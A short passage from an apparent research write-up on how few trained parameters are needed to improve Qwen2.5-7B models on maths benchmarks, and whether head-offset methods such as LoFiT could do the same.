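Some improvements need more parameters, however. Across six maths benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but gave the maths-specialised version of the model only 29%. With 100,352 parameters, the specialised model still got only 80%. Morris and colleagues also caution that their results cover only maths, where a program can check the answer.

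These tiny updates change weight matrices, so even one trained number produces an edit that varies with the input. They show that a model may need very few trained parameters, but they don't show that those parameters can be offsets on a few heads. The fixed-vector studies come closer to testing this, but they put a vector in every layer or used one as wide as the residual stream. Training LoFiT on SVAMP with a reward for correct answers would test whether its weakness there comes from the offsets or from learning to imitate written equations.
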